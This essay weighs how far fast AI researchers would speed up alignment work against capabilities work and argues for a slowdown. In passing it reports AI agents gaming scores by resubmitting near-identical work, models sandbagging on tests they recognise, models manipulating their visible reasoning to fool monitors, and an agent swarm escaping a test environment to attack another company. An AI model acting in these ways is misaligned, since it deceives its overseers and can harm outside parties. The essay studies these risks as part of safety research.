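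People disagree widely about how easy interpretability results are to check. Wehner gives the field 3.88 out of 10 for feedback, while *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026), a rougher ranking by someone moving into the field, gives it 5 out of 5. The gap would make more sense if the scores were based on different kinds of claim. A researcher can test the claim that a feature represents Portuguese by turning the feature up and seeing whether the model starts writing in Portuguese. There is no similar test for the claim that a model has no hidden objective, and a search that finds nothing may only mean that the tool missed it. Labs most need to check claims of this second kind before they trust a model.

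Companies have a commercial reason to automate interpretability, because capabilities researchers can also use it to check whether a model has learned what they wanted. That should attract money and chips. But one of Hobbhahn's readers fears that if automated interpretability succeeds before anyone has a sound theory of alignment, it could help start a cycle of AI self-improvement with nothing to keep it safe.

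### Scalable oversight

The same rough ranking puts scalable oversight first among the fields that labs will automate, because they need it to automate everything else. The ranking comes with the caveat that this may be circular, since a lab may need good oversight before it can trust AI to do research on oversight. Wehner places scalable oversight second to last among his safety areas. Hobbhahn thinks the field is at an early stage and is limited mostly by a lack of ideas, so better execution won't help much yet.

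Progress on those ideas is limited by how fast researchers can think. A fast researcher could write new rules for a debate, look for ways to cheat, and try the rules out on AI judges in an afternoon. Some tests with real data don't need people either. In Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the correct labels already existed, so a computer could score every attempt.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that would take very different amounts of time. One would test whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another, a skill they would need when combining evidence from related studies. If the events have already happened and the model hasn't read about them, the test takes only as long as running the model. Another would have teams of non-experts, organised in different ways, use AI help to try to reproduce the results of finished research projects.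 A single trial could take weeks, because the participants read and learn at human speed.

Researchers also need finished projects that the model hasn't seen. They could use an older model, because more research has appeared since its training data ended. This saves waiting for new results, but the older model is less capable, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about the systems a lab will have to supervise next.

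A lab might need fewer human judges if skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also gets better at designing experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Researchers can score the predictions immediately, but they can't score a new experiment that way because they don't know whether the other model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will learn to reproduce their errors.

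A fast researcher could try hundreds of these training tasks and still not know which one had worked. To find out, researchers would need either a theory that predicts how skills carry over or a better way to judge the difficult task directly. Developing the theory would be mostly thought-bound, though testing it would require training models. Finding a better way to judge the task is an oversight problem, and often requires human participants. Labs could select and train their judges more carefully, or use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough on their own.

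### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Hobbhahn thinks building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research in general. He imagines agents working day and night on a million complex test scenarios, with people at first deciding which threats to test for. Such agents might arrive at least one model generation before AI that can automate AI research.

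This area also benefits from quantity. In a discussion of Wehner's forecast, a reader pointed out that many mediocre ideas do little to improve pretraining, while some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre material. Wehner agreed and thought dangerous-capability evaluations would benefit in this way. If a lab has 1,000 test tasks and 100 turn out to be faulty, it can drop those and use the rest.

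But even routine work in this area involves judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent attacking a model to find its weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation, and how to interpret what the model did. Generating many scenarios is much less useful if they all reflect the same poor choice.

The longest wait is for the model itself, and a lab can use that time to prepare. Hobbhahn wants developers to have safety tests ready to run as soon as a new model is trained. If a set of tests takes 90 days to build and a week to run, an ordinary team that starts when the model is ready needs about 14 weeks, while a team with a speed factor of 50 needs nine days. An ordinary team that built the tests in advance needs only seven days. Fast researchers would therefore help most when a new model has an ability that nobody prepared for.

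Some tests also have to come before others. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly, so Hobbhahn wants researchers to learn to measure that awareness before they rely on the results of other tests. Testing whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work takes even longer, because the beginners have to do the work.

Evaluators can easily check whether a model succeeded at a task such as retrieving a file from a protected computer, but a failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may not have had the right tools, or may have held back. As models improve, evaluators also need tasks that no current AI can solve but whose answers a computer can verify. An AI less capable than the model it is testing may struggle to invent them.

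### Training methods against known failures

Training a model not to lie under pressure or flatter its users is alignment work, but it closely resembles capabilities research. Wehner doesn't rate it as a safety area. The closest of his ten areas is post-training, the later training that shapes how a finished model behaves. He counts post-training as capabilities research and gives it 4.38 for labour and 7.38 for feedback. This work is much easier to check than alignment theory but gains much less from extra thinking.

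It is also where AI agents have had the most success on alignment so far. Even so, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training runs limited how much the agents could have gained from thinking faster. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Some of the thinking was worthwhile, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research that their agents normally read, the best method for sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. When the agents couldn't read one another's results, the figure fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the differences may be partly luck. More complicated methods and larger training sets did not reliably help. A fast researcher would probably gain more from reading widely before each run than from making its methods more elaborate.

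It could also prepare the benchmarks much faster. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each benchmark they considered, to check that it tested the right thing. That work is thought-bound, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design the measures as well as the methods, a flaw in a measure will spread to all the research that uses it.

Checks also have to cover more than the failure the researcher set out to fix, because a method that reduces one kind of bad behaviour can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures when they tested it on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

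Finding out how an agent achieved a score can take much longer than reading the score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, in which teams of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours at a time and typically submitted a couple of hundred results. In the first project, agents taught a model combinations of made-up concepts. The researcher in charge thought the project had gone well and did not notice that one agent had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in the hope of a lucky score.

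In the most successful project, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so it could no longer measure their progress. They then designed their own harder tests and found a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the project, new agents did much the same, which is encouraging but also suggests that running more copies would add little variety.

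In the third project, agents wrote a blog post for an AI judge to score. They soon found that the same text could get very different scores, so they kept resubmitting it. When the researchers asked them to try something new, they made slightly larger changes to the wording, then went back to resubmitting. As a project went on, the agents' reports also became so full of private jargon that people struggled to follow them. With much faster agents, the researchers would have had far more of these reports to read.

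### The five agendas compared

The table starts with the agendas where faster thinking would save the most time. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Agenda | Thought-bound share | Main wait | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory and agent foundations | Nearly all | Facts about systems that don't exist yet | Easy for proofs, very hard for definitions |
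| Interpretability | Large | Computer runs and access to a model's weights | Fairly easy for a single feature, hard for a claim that nothing is hidden |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Large when building tests, small when running them | The new model, then long test runs | Easy if the model succeeds, hard if it fails |
| Scalable oversight | Large when designing methods, small when testing them on people | Human judges | Fairly easy where experts know the answer, hard where nobody does |
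| Training methods against known failures | Small | Training runs | Easy to score, harder to tell whether the improvement is real and lasting |

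## Would alignment progress arrive in time?

A lab with fast AI researchers can also put them to work on capabilities, which would bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace, and AI researchers make capabilities research five times faster, so that dangerous AI arrives in two years. If alignment research also goes five times faster, it makes ten years' worth of progress in those two years, the same as it would have made without AI researchers. If it goes only twice as fast, it makes four years' worth. Fast researchers therefore improve the odds of solving alignment in time only if they speed up alignment more than they speed up capabilities.

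### Why the order matters

Wehner uses two scenarios to explain why he cares which research areas AI speeds up first. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, so one year brings as much progress as the decade from 2015 to 2025. Alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032 because it depends on new concepts and has few clear signs of success. In the other, AI helps solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, but capabilities research doesn't speed up until 2032 because it needs more computing power.

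The table counts progress from the start of 2030, in years of work at today's pace. It assumes that both speed-ups are tenfold and begin at the start of the year.

| | Capabilities first | Alignment first |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities progress by 2032 | 20 years | 2 years |
| Alignment progress by 2032 | 2 years | 20 years |
| Capabilities progress by 2034 | 40 years | 22 years |
| Alignment progress by 2034 | 22 years | 40 years |

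From 2032 onwards both fields advance at the same speed, but whichever started first stays 18 years ahead. If capabilities started first, alignment researchers would take until late 2033 to make as much progress as capabilities researchers had made by 2032, and by then they would face much stronger models.

Wehner forecasts that most capabilities areas will speed up first, but he doesn't give dates or say how long the gap will be. He also allows that one new model might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter much less.

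### Who would get the researchers?

Several companies' safety plans, including Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, rely on AI to help align its more capable successors. The writer Michael Dickens doubts that companies will use human-level AI this way, because most of the human researchers they employ now work on capabilities. He argues that if it will make sense to assign most of the AIs to alignment, it should already make sense to assign most of the people to it. He also expects the second-placed company to be at most a few months behind when the first builds human-level AI, so the leader will have the same competitive reason to keep advancing capabilities as it has today.

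Companies could reply that today's AI is far from dangerous and that their priorities will change as the danger gets closer. Dickens finds this hard to believe because he thinks they are already behaving recklessly. Some have since given up a little speed. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Dario Amodei had disclosed a delay at Anthropic too. But delaying a training run is a much smaller step than moving most of a company's researchers to alignment.

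Ryan Greenblatt replied to Dickens that the plan may not need most of a company's resources. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment and keeps spending 5% once it has human-level AI. That share would then provide a far more powerful workforce, just as alignment became harder. Greenblatt thinks a larger share would always improve the odds, but a constant one might be enough to keep up with the growing difficulty.

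He also gave reasons why alignment might gain more than capabilities from the same increase in labour. Safety research is currently limited more by a shortage of researchers than of chips, and people could in principle solve much of it through theory, without any computing. Capabilities research can't get nearly as far without experiments. Alignment might also have a solution that keeps working as models improve, whereas capabilities researchers have to keep finding better algorithms.

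Amdahl's formula shows how large the advantage from labour could be. In an invented example, thinking takes up 90% of the time on alignment projects but only 50% on capabilities projects. A speed factor of 50 would then make alignment 8.5 times faster and capabilities twice as fast. Alignment researchers would do more than four times as much work before the deadline as without AI. But if only a quarter of their results were good enough to use, the advantage would almost disappear. Greenblatt's argument about labour and Wehner's about feedback can therefore both be right, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

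Dickens agreed that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be. He also thought Greenblatt's hopes for theory conflicted with Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models, since the company has said it needs to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, alignment will also need more and more computing power. Another reader gave an example from interpretability, where Anthropic researchers estimated that finding every feature in one of their models would take much more computing power than training it did.

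Greenblatt's 5% was only an example, and figures for the real share are scarce. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% applied only to the compute it had secured by then. Its researchers' safety work grew 77% during 2026, but that work's share of the total may not have grown. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but this includes informing the public about them. Counting staff will also become less useful as agents take over the work, because one safety researcher with a thousand agents may have more labour available than a whole department without them.

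Companies may also fund only the alignment work that helps them sell models. One participant in the discussion suggested that they would spend on alignment only where misalignment visibly slowed capabilities progress. Such a company would train its agents not to cheat on programming tasks, because customers complain about it. It would have much less reason to look for scheming, which might not harm the company until the scheming model was powerful.

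That incentive could improve if companies come to need safety research to keep building. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are in their monitoring. Labs monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because newer models can manipulate that reasoning, or do without it on some complex tasks. A lab that wouldn't train a stronger model until it had better monitoring would have a commercial reason to put its best AI researchers on the problem. It would also be tempted to accept weak but reassuring evidence that its monitoring had improved.

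### A dangerous middle period

Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for how much people have to invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe. He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

He thinks the risk will be fairly low for the first human-level systems, because an AI about as smart as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. The AI would struggle to gather much power or to secretly run a leading research lab, which takes an enormous number of chips. It could stay inside its developer's lab and quietly steer the research, but the developer controls the hardware and can watch for this.

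Cotton-Barratt also expects the tax to be lower for strong superintelligence. By then, researchers will have had a lot of practice with dangerous systems and will probably have worked out much of the general theory of aligning them. They may know how to build minds that think safely without much oversight. In the intermediate period, AI could already do enormous harm while the theory was still unfinished.

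Research automation is also likely to be most uneven during this middle period, when AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. Earlier, people are automating each field at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Later, AI can do almost any kind of research, and progress in a field depends largely on how much compute people give it.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that alignment research could get ahead of capabilities research. He thinks the reverse is more likely, because metrics for capabilities are easier to design and because good alignment work may require the philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safer. He suspects that AI with a deep enough understanding of alignment could judge the work without simple metrics. Capabilities research would then have only a temporary advantage, but it would last through the period when safety matters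 most.

One of his readers was less hopeful about what comes afterwards, and saw only a 30% to 40% chance that a superintelligence, even one trying to do what people wanted, would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid a philosophical mistake that caused an existential catastrophe. If the reader is right, the safety tax might stay high for much longer.

The low tax at the start isn't certain either, because it depends partly on labs keeping their AI under control. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would mean that containment had failed, though it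 would fall short of the existential catastrophe Cotton-Barratt has in mind.

Fast humanlike researchers would become available just before the middle period, at a stage when AI is already useful for alignment research but not yet so hard to keep safe. On Cotton-Barratt's picture, a cautious lab would want to stay at that stage as long as it could.

### Is capabilities research already speeding up?

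In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported finding no significant acceleration of its AI research overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, adds that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% to 91%. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

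Google's leaders sounded more excited. In mid-October, co-founder Sergey Brin said that AI development at the company was accelerating and that its models had begun helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this process, recursive self-improvement, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

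These statements can all be true, because AI can contribute a lot to a better model without making the whole research process much faster, especially if people still have to guide most of the changes. Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released three more models in five weeks, but frequent releases are weak evidence of faster research. A lab can develop several versions side by side, and the four Gemini 4 models made different trade-offs between speed and depth. Google also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so some of the improvement may have come from chips.

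Anthropic sees a clearer acceleration. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats this estimate as somewhat too high. It also warns that an eightfold increase in the code each engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will be ready. Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

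Forecasts of recursive self-improvement vary partly because people use the term for different things. Kavukcuoglu used it for help that AI already gives. In October, Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, most of them from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set a stricter test in May, when he gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

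If Clark is right, there may be only a short time between the first AI that can do alignment research well and the first that can build a stronger AI by itself. The two abilities overlap a lot and might even arrive together.

### Six months with a speed factor of 50

As an illustration, suppose fast researchers have six months to work on alignment before dangerous AI arrives. At a speed factor of 50, each can do 25 years of thinking in that time. Suppose also that an important experiment takes 2.5 weeks to run, and that an ordinary researcher needs another five weeks to interpret the result and prepare the next experiment. A fast researcher does those five weeks of work in less than a day.

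| | Ordinary researcher | Speed factor 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in six months | 6 months | 25 years |
| Successive experiments in six months | 3.5 | 10 |
| Thinking gained from one more month | 1 month | 4 years 2 months |
| Successive experiments gained from one more month | 0.6 | 1.7 |

If it had enough chips, the lab could test 20 ideas in each round, for a total of 200 experiments. It would still have only about ten chances to look at the results and choose what to test next.

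Doubling the speed factor to 100 would give each researcher another 25 years of thinking but would hardly change the number of experiments. Another six months at the original speed would add as much thinking time and also allow ten more rounds of experiments.

A month of delay therefore helps a lab with fast researchers more than one without, because it adds 50 times as much thinking and nearly three times as many rounds of experiments. Fast researchers also help a lab more when it has more time, because they can act on the results of their experiments. With only 2.5 weeks left, they could do about two and a half years of thinking but would see the result of only one experiment.

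The same effect appears in the 25-year pieces of research in Soares's model. A fast researcher could finish one in six months only if it consisted entirely of thinking. With an extra year, thinking would have to make up about 96% of the original 25 years, and with two extra years, about 92%. That extra year or two could let a theorist test an idea on real models several times before anyone had to rely on it.

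A delay also helps the people who check the work by giving them more time, since they read at human speed no matter how fast the researchers are.

The time available may be only six months because AI has sped up capabilities research. Suppose dangerous AI would have been two years away without that acceleration. In two years, an ordinary researcher could have done about 14 experiments in a row. If capabilities research goes four times faster, the two years shrink to six months, and the fast researcher has time for only ten experiments. Alignment would then get far more theory but fewer rounds of experiments than it would have without any AI researchers.

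With these numbers, experimental alignment work falls behind if capabilities research speeds up by more than about 2.9 times. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate is below that threshold, and the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff reported is above it. Neither figure measures capabilities research as a whole, and alignment researchers can't yet count on a speed factor of 50. Still, the example shows how easily theoretical alignment work could keep up with capabilities research while experimental work falls behind.

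Some capabilities research would shorten the experiments. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Labs have already tuned the code they use for large models, so the gains there would probably be much smaller. But if better code cut a 2.5-week run to one week, the fast researcher could do about 24 experiments in six months instead of ten. Capabilities researchers could use the same code, which might bring the deadline closer again.

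### The case for slowing down

Carlsmith lists several reasons automated alignment research could fail in practice even if it works in principle: too little time, compute, training data, or effort. Restraining AI capabilities directly addresses the lack of time. It can also free compute, because chips that would have trained a stronger model could run alignment experiments instead.

Wehner notes that there is less public material on safety research than on capabilities research, and suggests that researchers publish their notes and failed experiments and record their brainstorming sessions. Collecting this data would take some time, but people could do it before fast AI researchers arrive. Writing detailed research proposals in advance would also help, because the AI would need fewer new ideas of its own.

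A delay doesn't guarantee more safety research, though, since a company could use the time to work on its products. Wehner proposes giving safety researchers first use of each new model, for example for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. With a speed factor of 50, that one-month delay to capabilities work would allow about four years of thinking per researcher. He also wants companies to commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research.

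A head start would be especially valuable to researchers outside the labs. A commenter on another post pointed out that as progress speeds up, a fixed delay in getting access to the newest model puts people further behind. If capabilities research went ten times faster, a 90-day-old model would be as out of date as a model about two and a half years old is today.

Greenblatt thinks that pausing capabilities for even a few years once AI is roughly at human level, and using the time for safety, would "massively improve the situation", but he considers such a pause unlikely. Amodei rejects a pause but wants a slowdown. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He says slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers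 from the weak models of the time. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The six-month example partly supports him. A month of delay before fast researchers exist gives each human theorist one more month of thinking, while a month of delay afterwards gives each AI theorist more than four years. But governments and companies need time to agree on a slowdown, and they can't leave that until the final six months. Cotton-Barratt draws a similar conclusion from his safety-tax argument and wants more political work now, so that people can coordinate when the tax is highest. He thinks AI might help them do it.

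Proposals to slow AI development have become more specific. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and to verify that everyone has paused, before any AI can build its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers an actual pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that includes safety testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would still let AI do some of the research, so the length of the delay would depend on where lawmakers set them.

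Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Yet he sees one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly: people need them to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. The argument is more convincing for defences that today's models can't build than for alignment research they could already do if companies gave them the time and chips.

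A slowdown also helps alignment research more if the lab stops training stronger models but lets alignment researchers use and study the best one it has. If the lab cuts off their access to that model for security reasons, as OpenAI partly did with Astra in August, they still gain time but lose much of what they need for their experiments.

A lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and Dickens worries that a less careful company could overtake a careful one. Both therefore want coordination, although Amodei would start with democratic countries and Dickens wants a global slowdown.

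Without coordination, the leading lab can delay only for as long as its lead lasts. If it were three months ahead and spent all of that time on alignment, each researcher with a speed factor of 50 would get 12.5 years of thinking time and could run about five experiments in a row. After that, the lab would have to resume capabilities work or persuade its rival to slow down too.
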